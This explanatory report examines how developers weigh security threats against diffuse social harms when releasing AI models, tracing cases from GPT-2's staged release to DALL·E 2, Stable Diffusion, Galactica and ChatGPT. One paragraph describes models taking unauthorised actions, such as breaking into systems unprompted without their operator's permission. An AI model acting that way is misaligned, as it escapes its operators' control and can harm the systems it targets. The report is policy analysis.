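# How security threats and diffuse social harms influence AI developers' release decisions

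## Release decisions and the two kinds of risk

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of whether, when, in what form and to whom to make a model available. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta face this choice with every large model they train, while researchers, governments, campaigners and their own staff warn them about what the model might do. Some warnings are about security threats, such as the model helping someone break into a computer network or make a weapon. Others are about harms spread thinly across society, such as misinformation, lost jobs or the copying of creative work. In 2019, OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages amid fears of machine-written misinformation. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was skilled at breaking into software.

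Comparing how much the two kinds of warning have influenced developers requires knowing what release options developers have and how the two kinds of harm differ.

### What a developer can choose

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it. A release decision therefore mostly determines who gets the weights and, if nobody outside the company does, who may send requests to the computers that hold them. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) sorted the releases of 2018 to 2022 into six steps: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, accessible through a programming interface (an API), downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. Each step towards openness makes a model easier for outsiders to study but makes its use harder to control. Most releases since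 then fit one of five options, which merge some of these steps and treat release to a selected group as a separate option.

A developer that doesn't release a model keeps the weights and all use of the model inside the company, and can choose to release it later. But its staff and automated systems still use the model, and thieves can still take the weights. After an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET argued in *Fortune* that oversight has to cover the systems companies use internally as well as tests before release.

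Restricted release gives a model only to vetted organisations or users. Anthropic let roughly 50 organisations use Mythos Preview, including Microsoft, Apple and the security firm CrowdStrike, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines a variant in which vetted users access a model with a dangerous skill through a separate secured connection, while everyone else gets a version without that skill. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can revoke a user's access at any time. But Solaiman points out that users can share screens and passwords, and that anyone who has received the weights can pass them on.

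In a staged release, a developer releases weaker versions first, or gives only a few people access at first, and watches what happens before going further. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months. Staging gives the developer time and lets it stop between stages, but it cannot take back weights it has already published. A leak can also shorten that time. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers, intending to publish the weights afterwards, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

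Most people use AI models on the developer's own servers, through a chat website or an API. The researcher Toby Shevlane named this arrangement structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its appeal: the developer can enforce rules of use, monitor users and revoke access. For example, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both for every customer the same day. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* records that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with extra blocks on cybersecurity questions. However, a developer cannot recall what users made with a model before losing access.

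A developer gives up this kind of control when it publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), such a release "cannot be revoked". Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues note in *Beyond Release* (2025) that users can weaken or remove the content filters, and that a model on private hardware is hard or impossible to monitor. The cost of hardware keeps some people from running large models, but the developer cannot raise that cost after release. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, even at reduced precision, took eight high-end chips costing a total of at least $200,000, while the smallest models derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer.

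### Security threats and diffuse harms

A security threat is the danger that a model will carry out a specific damaging act, such as launching a cyberattack or building a weapon, or help someone else do so. A diffuse harm is damage spread over many people, each of whom loses a little or suffers from many causes at once.

Other researchers classify AI risks differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which puts cyberattacks and political manipulation in one group and effects on the labour market in another. *Beyond the individual*, by the legal scholar Smuha (2021), separates harm to a person, to a group and to an interest of society as a whole. A biased face-recognition system wrongs the people it discriminates against, but people it never scans also have an interest in living in a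 society that treats its citizens equally. The distinction between security threats and diffuse harms has the narrower purpose of showing how easily a developer can act on a warning before release.

Two hypothetical models show why that matters. Model A makes a certain kind of cyberattack easier, raising the chance of a $1 billion attack in a given year from 1% to 2%. The added expected loss is (0.02 − 0.01) × $1,000,000,000, or $10 million a year. Model B wastes ten cents' worth of time per year for each of 100 million people, for example through fake product reviews. That is 100,000,000 × $0.10, also $10 million a year. Although the expected losses are equal, a company can quite easily write a rule that keeps model A off the market until someone fixes it, but would struggle to write one for model B.

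Part of the reason is that model A's developer can test it before anyone outside the company uses it. Engineers set up a practice network, tell the model to break in and count how often it succeeds. This measures the model's ability, not the rise from 1% to 2%, which nobody can observe. But the company can still base a rule on ability by setting a capability threshold, a level fixed in advance at which it must strengthen safeguards or stop. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, had the highest level of cyber ability defined in its own rules.

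Nobody can build a practice network that would reveal model B's harm, which appears only once very many people use it or live among its users. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains that measuring such a harm requires choosing an outcome, a period and a baseline, and that an average over all users can hide a group that suffers badly. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), wide deployment can produce collective effects that nobody could predict by examining one model. Developers can test how persuasive a model is, and Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content. But no laboratory test shows whether that persuasiveness would damage an election.

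An attack also happens at an identifiable time, which California's legislators relied on in SB 53, their 2025 law on the largest models (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Under the law, a "catastrophic risk" involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". An attack slightly bigger than the invented one could qualify if the model carried it out without meaningful human supervision. Model B could do a thousand times its present damage and never qualify, because its ten-cent losses do not come from a single incident. Smuha observes that societal harm tends to emerge late and from repetition. By then, the developer may have replaced the model several times.

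Damage from a break-in is also easier to trace to one model than damage from fake reviews. Investigators of a break-in have server logs and perhaps the developer's record of requests. Fake reviews come from a dozen models and from people, and no single review does the harm. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy made traceability part of its definition of catastrophe by covering only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) objects that this overlooks indirect causes and the cumulative effect of many systems that are not catastrophic individually.

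Diffuse harms are also harder to take to court. A company that loses $1 billion will hire lawyers, but a person who loses ten cents will probably never notice (Smuha's "knowledge gap problem") and would not find it worth a lawsuit anyway (the "threshold problem"). In principle, 100 million people who each lost ten cents could sue together for their $10 million. Courts have come to admit class members and "statistical victims", according to *A relationship and not a thing* (2022), but how to add up harms that are only probable remains unsettled. Regulators have much the same trouble because EU rules focus on individual harm, an identifiable incident and clear causality, according to *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium). *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) finds that companies will probably spend too little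 on preventing harms for which it is hard to hold any one company liable, such as falling trust in online sources.

The two kinds of risk differ less clearly on the fifth point, whether withholding one model prevents the harm. A security threat can be limited to one model for some months, and withholding model A prevents attacks during that time. Withholding it achieves very little once a rival sells an equally capable model or someone publishes the weights of one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, on conditions that include publicly admitting the adjustment. Anthropic made a related argument in June 2026, when it protested that other public models could find the same software flaws that its own had found. A diffuse harm is hardly ever limited to one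 model. Model B's harm needs no special ability, so if its developer withheld it, people would use other models to produce the fake reviews that same day.

None of this reduces the $10 million loss from model B. There is still a case for stricter rules on model A, because a loss of $1 billion in one day can ruin its victims, while slow harm leaves time for correction after release. OpenAI, for instance, reserves its strictest tracking for risks that meet five criteria, one of which is that the damage would be immediate or impossible to remedy. Li and colleagues reply that the difficulty of measuring a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent. The case for stricter rules seems sound in the invented example, where each person affected by model B loses only ten cents. It is weaker where small harms accumulate into something nobody can repair, such as a lasting loss of trust in what people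 read.

Sexual deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, have features of both kinds of risk. They hurt a great many people, but each victim is identifiable and the injury is not small. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) recounts that in North Carolina, a person depicted in such an image can sue for damages and for an order to destroy it. A developer can also check before release whether an image model will produce sexual deepfakes. In these ways they resemble a security threat, but the harm comes one image at a time, and no single image would come close to meeting California's definition of catastrophe.

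Unauthorised actions, which a model takes on its own without its operator's permission, belong with the security threats because each has a time and a target. No person with a bad purpose is behind them, so they are not misuse and need different safeguards. Vetting customers, for example, does not protect against a model that breaks into a system unprompted. OpenAI therefore plans separately for malicious users and for misaligned models that cause harm autonomously.

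### How to tell whether a warning mattered

Developers respond to warnings in ways that run from nothing at all to shutting a model off. Five levels of response, in rising order, cover the range:

1. None: the developer releases as planned and changes nothing.
2. Statements or research: it acknowledges the risk, publishes a study or funds one.
3. Safeguards or product changes: it releases the model with new filters, trained refusals, account checks or missing features.
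4. Delay or restricted release: the model comes out later, or to fewer people.
5. Withdrawal or no release: the developer takes the model back or never lets it out.

The responses are ordered by how much they changed the release itself, not by how much harm they prevented. A good filter in a product with hundreds of millions of users may prevent more harm than a two-week delay.

A change that follows a warning may have another cause, so it is necessary to check the timing, the developer's stated reason, what the developer gave up, and other possible explanations. Timing can rule out a warning that came after the change, but it can rarely prove that an earlier warning caused it. The link was obvious when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of a government order, but a safeguard that appears a week after a critical newspaper story may have taken half a year to build.

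The reason a developer gives at the time of a release decision is some evidence of what influenced it, though weaker evidence for diffuse harms than for security threats. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) notes that without reporting laws, developers have little incentive to acknowledge harms publicly, because doing so can increase their legal and reputational exposure. A company that quietly fixes a problem it could be sued over leaves less of a record than one that announces a model is too powerful to release, so a developer's silence is poor evidence that a warning had no effect.

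CSET has applied the idea of costly signals to AI. These are statements or actions that would hurt whoever made them politically, reputationally or financially if they backed out. A looser version of the idea applies to release decisions. A company that gives up sales or annoys its customers for the sake of a safeguard probably takes the danger seriously, because such sacrifices are harder to fake. Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it could study and stop attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and conceded that the policy "carries real costs" with those customers.

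Even when a step costs a company money, the company may have taken it for reasons other than preventing harm. It may delay a release because a competitor's launch upset its plans, or restrict a model because serving it to everyone would take too much computing power. It may call a model dangerous for the publicity, or change a product because its lawyers expect a lawsuit. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had used a "veneer of safety" to market itself. That charge is hard to prove or refute for any single decision.

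Release decisions are also hard to interpret because caution and commercial interest often favor the same choice. Solaiman found that after GPT-2 the more powerful language models, especially those of large companies, tended to stay closed, and noted that developers withhold the means of copying a model because of concerns about competition and intellectual property as well as misuse. A company that keeps its weights and sells access can watch for abuse, but it also protects its trade secrets and charges for every request. Closed weights alone are therefore weak evidence that a warning influenced the decision, and lost sales or a launch delayed for a stated reason are better evidence.

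## GPT-2 and the fear of machine-written misinformation, 2019 to 2021

GPT-2 was a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text and can write by doing so repeatedly. OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, trained it on 8 million web pages and announced it on 14 February 2019 in the blog post *Better language models and their implications*. The model could continue a line or two of text for a page. When given an invented report of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it added a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. It also made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on well-covered subjects such as Brexit.

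OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). Phishing is close to a security threat because each attack has a specific victim and date. The rest was mostly diffuse harm, in which large amounts of easily produced false text would make everything else online a little harder to trust. Nobody had yet seen GPT-2 do any of this, but OpenAI withheld the full model, its training code and its dataset, and published a version less than a tenth of the size.

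### How OpenAI reached the decision

The fullest account of the decision is in Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, which draws on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled staff playing with GPT-2 during 2018 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". People told Cameron not to release it before the US midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Theresa May and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron sent samples to colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

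OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model only partly out of fear of fake news. AI researchers normally published their models along with their papers, and Cameron thought that if the field didn't start changing that habit while the idea still seemed like a joke, it would not be ready in five years, when it might matter a great deal. Cameron and a colleague on the policy team, Robin, both described the decision as partly symbolic. Google also hastened the decision. In January 2019 its researchers named "realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a similar system, and OpenAI's staff wanted to frame the subject first.

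### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. By May it had settled on a staged release. Solaiman later described the intervals between stages as time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights. OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later corrected them to the figures below.

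| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI shared alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | A research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; access to the two largest for selected partners |
| 20 August | 774 million | A draft contract for sharing models; a technical report |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

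OpenAI reported what it learned during GPT-2's release in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), which it issued in August and revised in November. Much of the evidence came from four university partners. Cornell studied whether people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon examined the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily software could detect its output after the model was trained further.

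At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain showed people news articles written by GPT-2. A person had first selected the articles from the model's outputs, as a propagandist presumably would. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In the August 2019 post announcing the release of the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

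A later Cornell survey compared the sizes on a ten-point credibility scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small gain between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. This reasoning was sensible but limited, because the surveys measured what people thought of a text that a researcher had shown them. They provide very little evidence about whether fabricated articles would find readers or change anyone's vote.

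Detection was harder than some researchers had hoped. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. It had estimated in August that a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a website received a million posts a day, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both kinds would catch 9,500 of the machine-written posts. It would also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag only 990.

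The Middlebury researchers gave GPT-2 extra training on four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had come across people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

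That finding deserves limited weight because OpenAI could read what people wrote about GPT-2 but could not see how they used downloaded copies, and it conceded that it could not know of every threat. The public had only the weaker versions of GPT-2 until November. Someone who received machine-written spam also could not have told which model wrote it. According to Shevlane, a colleague had alarmed Cameron in April by pointing out that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good release decisions.

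### Outsiders rebuild the model

OpenAI had admitted from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. The methods were well known, the training text came from the public internet, and Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model built specifically to write fake news. People rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by humans. The team withheld the largest version from the public but gave it to researchers who asked by email, after the lead author, Rowan Zellers, looked them up on Google.

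A German undergraduate, Connor Leahy, announced in June that he had rebuilt the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called him and explained the possible misuses in more detail, which moved Leahy a little. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, then told him that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm, but that AI laboratories needed to get used to caution before they built something worse. That persuaded him, and he kept the model to himself. (It turned out to be a good deal weaker than the original.)

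Two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, finally undid the plan. On 20 August OpenAI noted that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size, and two days later the students released one. Its performance fell between that of OpenAI's two largest versions. In September the software company Salesforce published the weights of CTRL, which was slightly bigger than GPT-2 and easier to steer towards a chosen subject or style. The Grover team then released its largest model too, arguing that similar ones were already public.

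Google's cloud service gave Leahy computing time worth about $43,000 and the Brown students about $500,000 worth, most of which they spent on failed variations. It also helped the Grover and Salesforce teams. According to Gokaslan, Google did this as marketing, because its chips were for a while the easiest way to train such models, and papers that used them would bring in paying customers. But the cloud team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

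Shevlane estimates that staged release kept malicious users from getting a model like the full GPT-2 for four to seven months. Each copy that others made weakened the case for withholding the model, and OpenAI took account of this. In May it listed the chance of replication among its reasons for releasing the 355-million-parameter version. In November it said it was releasing the full model to complete its original plan and give other developers a test case, but Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed. When OpenAI released the full model, anyone had been able to download a close substitute for nearly eleven weeks.

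The secrecy had encouraged some of the copying. Zellers's group had asked for access to GPT-2, but OpenAI offered only a demonstration version that was no use for the group's planned research, so the group built its own. The Brown students had also wanted to study the original but failed to get it. Leahy was drawn by the mystique.

### Publicity, research and the comparison with software flaws

One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that the reaction from academics in the field had been largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for attention. OpenAI added to the suspicion by briefing journalists before other scientists, and it was also about to start raising money from investors. Shevlane points out that a developer can hardly escape this charge, because a new and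 powerful ability both earns scientific credit and creates the risk. Anyone who warns about their own model therefore sounds as if they are boasting about it.

Some critics doubted that GPT-2 posed much danger. One researcher joked that it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test of word prediction by 0.8, "So it's dangerous now." The figure was correct (17.5 against 18.3, where lower is better), but a small gain on such a test can accompany a visible change in what a model writes, and OpenAI's staff saw GPT-2's long, coherent passages as a large advance. Other critics said that GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful to a propagandist. That objection was fair in February 2019 but much weaker by September, after the release of Grover and CTRL, whose output was easier to control.

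Zellers complained that OpenAI had shut out the people who could build defences. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, because when adversaries built better generators nobody would be able to counter them. He had some evidence, since his team had turned Grover into a detector of its own fake news. Robin replied that AI researchers could help with detection but had no idea how someone might use such a model to topple a government in East Africa, so OpenAI needed experts on disinformation. Both arguments seem right, since four partnerships were too few for either kind of work.

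OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw privately and publishing the details once there has been time to fix it. The term "zero-day" in Howard's title draws on the same comparison, since it refers to a flaw still unknown to those who could fix it. When Salesforce released CTRL, it used the comparison to argue the opposite case, that defenders need access to dangerous tools, as they do in information security.

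The analogy to software security is strained, whichever side uses it. A software company can send a patch to every customer, but no equivalent fix could protect all readers from plausible lies. The closest equivalent was a detector, which websites would have to pay for, users would have to accept, and a better model might evade. Shevlane doubts that openness always helps defence more than misuse. Withholding a model has a similar weakness, because a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare. After nine months, OpenAI had only a detector it did not trust on its own and some useful but preliminary research.

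Defenders of the decision mostly focused on the longer term. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse their models. On this view, it didn't matter much whether GPT-2 itself was dangerous.

### What other researchers did

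An article in Lawfare described OpenAI as a "norm entrepreneur" and credited it with influencing others within eight months. Reasonable evidence supports this. Hugging Face, a company otherwise committed to open publication, declined to release a large model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, although it said it thought the danger of fake news was overstated. Nvidia trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and published the code but not the weights, which Cameron attributed to fear of bad publicity. In early 2020, Microsoft withheld the weights of a 17-billion-parameter model, according to Cameron because of concern about generated text.

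Companies could enforce release decisions on their staff, and they employed lawyers and press officers who worried about those decisions. Universities had nothing comparable. Many of the academics Shevlane interviewed did not think the matter was their responsibility. A senior industry researcher could not imagine a model that would do more harm than good, because they believed knowledge was beneficial. A doctoral student in Canada thought everything he worked on would be pretty harmful, but carried on because he believed somebody else would do it otherwise.

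In 2020 NeurIPS, the field's most prestigious conference, responded to concern about risk by reviewing papers on ethical grounds and asking authors to discuss how their work affects society. Reviewers flagged 13 papers and rejected four of them, in a year when the conference accepted nearly 2,000. Authors resented the statements and mostly wrote poor ones, and the organisers weakened the requirement in 2021.

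### How much the fear of misinformation explains

GPT-2 is a clear case of delay, the fourth of the five levels of response. OpenAI's staff were worrying about fake news months before the decision, which fits the explanation the company gave. They later told Shevlane, under pseudonyms, the same thing the company had said publicly, which makes the stated reason more credible than a press release alone would.

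OpenAI gave up little by delaying the release. The delay cost it no revenue because it had no product to sell, though it lost some goodwill among academics, and Cameron said that they had expected a bad reception. The company also gained a great deal of attention. Publicity may well have been a welcome side effect, but it is a poor explanation for months of contracts with partners and work on detection. Trade secrecy is an even weaker explanation, because OpenAI released the full model publicly in November.

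The best-supported rival explanation is the wish to set a precedent. Cameron and Robin both acknowledged this motive, and it persuaded Leahy when the argument about disinformation had not. Fear of misinformation probably did help delay GPT-2, but some people who supported the delay were more worried about much more powerful future systems. It is hard to say whether OpenAI would have held the model back over fake news alone.

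OpenAI's decision also depended on which harms it was looking for. A staged release makes sense only for an ability that nobody else already offers, and Shevlane observes that this pushed the discussion towards writing text, where GPT-2 was ahead. Language models could also help governments monitor what people write, but surveillance played little part in the decision. Google's BERT was already public and about as good for that purpose, so withholding GPT-2 would have made no clear difference.

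### GPT-3 and access through OpenAI's servers

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. It wrote news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones. If the fear of machine-written misinformation was justified in 2019, it was more justified in 2020. Yet in June OpenAI opened a test version of its first commercial product, an API for GPT-3, rather than announcing another staged release.

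This arrangement solved several problems OpenAI had faced with GPT-2. OpenAI could forbid particular uses, such as targeted political messaging, and allow the rest, whereas staged release had meant withholding the whole model from everyone. It could also vet developers who wanted to build products on GPT-3 and monitor what customers did with it. Academics could experiment with the model without holding a copy that might leak. Robin saw the API as "following up on some unfinished business from GPT-2".

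The commercial reasons were at least as strong. OpenAI had become a for-profit company, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it in 2019. According to Cameron, the API began in early 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, and then people noticed that it might be good enough to sell. Cameron said that the company had "a slight incentive to try and make some money" and that showing it could do so was good for relations with Microsoft. Shevlane leaves open whether the safeguards were part of the plan or a bonus of the business strategy.

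A company that needed revenue would very likely have kept GPT-3's weights private even if nobody had worried about fake news. The rules and monitoring are better evidence of concern about misuse. They took staff time and turned some customers away, and Shevlane notes that such monitoring was uncommon among companies selling access to AI. He thinks the few rivals offering similar models probably put less effort into it. On this reading, commercial motives explain most of the decision to sell access and keep the weights, while warnings about misuse, including misinformation, shaped the terms of access.

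Caution about future AI also affected the timing. To avoid setting off a race, OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for some months and deliberately made it, in Cameron's words, "a really big, dull paper", with no blog post to introduce it. The paper avoided attention, but in July 2020 early customers of the product posted examples of GPT-3 writing working software, and worldwide searches for its name rose sharply.

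Copies of GPT-3 were much slower to appear than copies of GPT-2, mainly because of the expense. Leahy, who had kept his version of GPT-2 private, now wanted an open GPT-3 so that researchers without much money could study how to make such systems safe. He helped to lead EleutherAI, a group of volunteers formed to build one. Google's free computing was no longer enough. A cloud company, CoreWeave, offered to buy the hardware, but in April 2021 Leahy told Shevlane that a worldwide chip shortage was holding up hundreds of processors. By February 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, EleutherAI had released a model roughly a ninth the size of GPT-3.

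## Image, voice and chat models released or withheld, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, developers with similar models received similar warnings but often made opposite decisions about release. Comparing pairs of these developers helps separate the effect of a warning from the effect of competition, because both companies in each pair knew about the danger.

### DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In February 2022, OpenAI invited a "red team" of about 25 outside researchers to look for flaws in DALL·E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. That spring, it first offered the model to 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. According to a *Washington Post* report reproduced in phpfastnews' *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy* (2024), most of the red team's findings concerned realistic pictures of people, which users could create to harass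 or bully others. The team advised OpenAI to block realistic faces completely, both in generated pictures and in uploaded photographs.

OpenAI took only part of this advice. It let DALL·E 2 draw realistic faces because, according to its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, removing the feature would have kept the company from working out how to offer it safely. But OpenAI asked early users not to share those faces. It also rejected uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, according to its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*.

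OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that users had made over 3 million images by May. The company's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images users downloaded or shared, and reviewers confirmed about 30% of those flags as violations. Even if users had downloaded or shared every image, that would be fewer than 1,500 flags and about 450 confirmed violations. These numbers are low, but OpenAI had hand-picked the users, and the counts exclude any violations its systems missed.

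OpenAI was then admitting up to 1,000 people a week to DALL·E. In July, it promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people within weeks, and set a price of $15 for 115 credits. It ended the waiting list on 28 September.

By then anyone could download a rival model, Stable Diffusion. Stability AI, a London start-up, had published its weights on 22 August, after a short researchers-only release that a leak had already undercut. Its head, Emad Mostaque, dismissed restrictions like OpenAI's as a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users". The licence made users responsible for using the model legally and ethically. The software included a filter for unwanted images, but Stability AI acknowledged in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* that users could adjust it. Within weeks people had made degrading pictures of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Reddit had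 banned several forums for AI-made pornography.

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, blamed both companies. They knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive pictures out of DALL·E 2, but argued that OpenAI had shown such a model was possible and published enough detail for others to copy it. OpenAI had foreseen this, acknowledging in its risk document that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies" (quoted in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures). OpenAI's filters also had gaps that Casper and colleagues did not find, and seem to have stopped pornography better than fake news. The *Post*'s reporter obtained a realistic picture of protesters breaking down the White House gates, and was able to upload photographs of Elon Musk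 and Mark Zuckerberg.

Stable Diffusion probably hastened OpenAI's loosening of its rules, which was already under way. OpenAI had allowed users to share realistic faces in June, and Midjourney, another rival, had opened in July with fewer restrictions. On 19 September, four weeks after Stable Diffusion's release, OpenAI let users edit photographs of real faces again. It dropped the waiting list nine days later. In *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), OpenAI credited better filters and lessons from real use, and didn't mention competitors. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who studies faked images, told KQED that OpenAI's safeguards "in some ways don't matter anymore" because of Stable Diffusion.

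The waiting list cost OpenAI sales, since at least a million people wanted a product it could have sold them. Limited computing power might also explain the waiting list, but not the rules on faces. Those rules are the clearest effect of the red team's warning, though they were much weaker than the team had asked for.

Not all other developers became more permissive. Midjourney added filters and had 40 moderators. In November 2022, Stability AI removed much of the sexual material from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) described this and other changes as controversial. After users complained, Stability AI relaxed the filtering in version 2.1. Google withheld its image models Imagen and Parti, citing bias, harassment and misinformation. It also had less need than a start-up to sell images. By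 early 2024 it was offering a later version of Imagen to businesses and in its chatbot.

OpenAI has since replaced its ban on images of public figures with a rule that allows images of adult public figures unless they opt out. The rule applied from the launch of the image generator described in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). That generator can produce photorealistic pictures and transform uploaded ones. OpenAI still uses filters, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.0* describes checks on the request, any uploaded picture and the finished image.

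### Galactica and ChatGPT

Meta released Galactica, a language model for science, in November 2022. Its training data included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised that it could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. It also produced text that was fluent but false, and sometimes offensive. Scientists protested, and Meta closed the public demonstration on 17 November, after three days.

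Meta withdrew only the Galactica demo website. The team offered the models to researchers who asked, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022). Nearly two weeks later, *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) noted that anyone could still use the code.

Three people at Meta have given different explanations for withdrawing Galactica. Joelle Pineau, a head of AI research, gave the official one in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model launched two weeks before* (2023), saying that Meta wanted to make sure the model misled nobody. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief Yann LeCun calls ChatGPT "not particularly innovative"* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said the team itself decided to withdraw the model, to protect its own mental health, without interference from management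 or press officers. Ross Taylor, a member of the team, said in remarks collected by the programmer Willison (2023) that eight overstretched people had put out a raw model "without checks".

Criticism plainly caused Meta to withdraw Galactica, but hostility towards the team may have mattered as much as the danger of false science. Meta gave up little by withdrawing it, because Galactica was a research project with no revenue.

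OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November with the same defect. Its announcement warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" (OpenAI, 2022) and said these were hard to fix, partly because training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer. OpenAI had trained the model on human ratings of its answers, which it said had substantially reduced harmful and untruthful output, and added a filter for unsafe content. The release falls at the third level of the five-level scale, safeguards without delay.

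ChatGPT was not obviously more truthful than Galactica. LeCun said ChatGPT produced more false information, though he was defending his own company's model and gave no figures. But the two products raised different expectations. Pineau thought people had treated Galactica as a tool for writing their papers, whereas OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a general chatbot that it was still testing.

The date of ChatGPT's release had more to do with competitors than with safety. In *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, Roose (2023) cited people familiar with OpenAI who said executives feared a rival would launch a chatbot before GPT-4, which they planned to release in early 2023. In mid-November, the executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. Reuters, in a report carried by Inside Retail in June 2026, named the rival as Anthropic. Roose's sources also said executives wanted feedback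 to improve GPT-4, so the reason OpenAI gave in public was genuine but incomplete. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch, according to reporting quoted by Willison (2023), so it is hard to believe that the company had just seriously debated misinformation.

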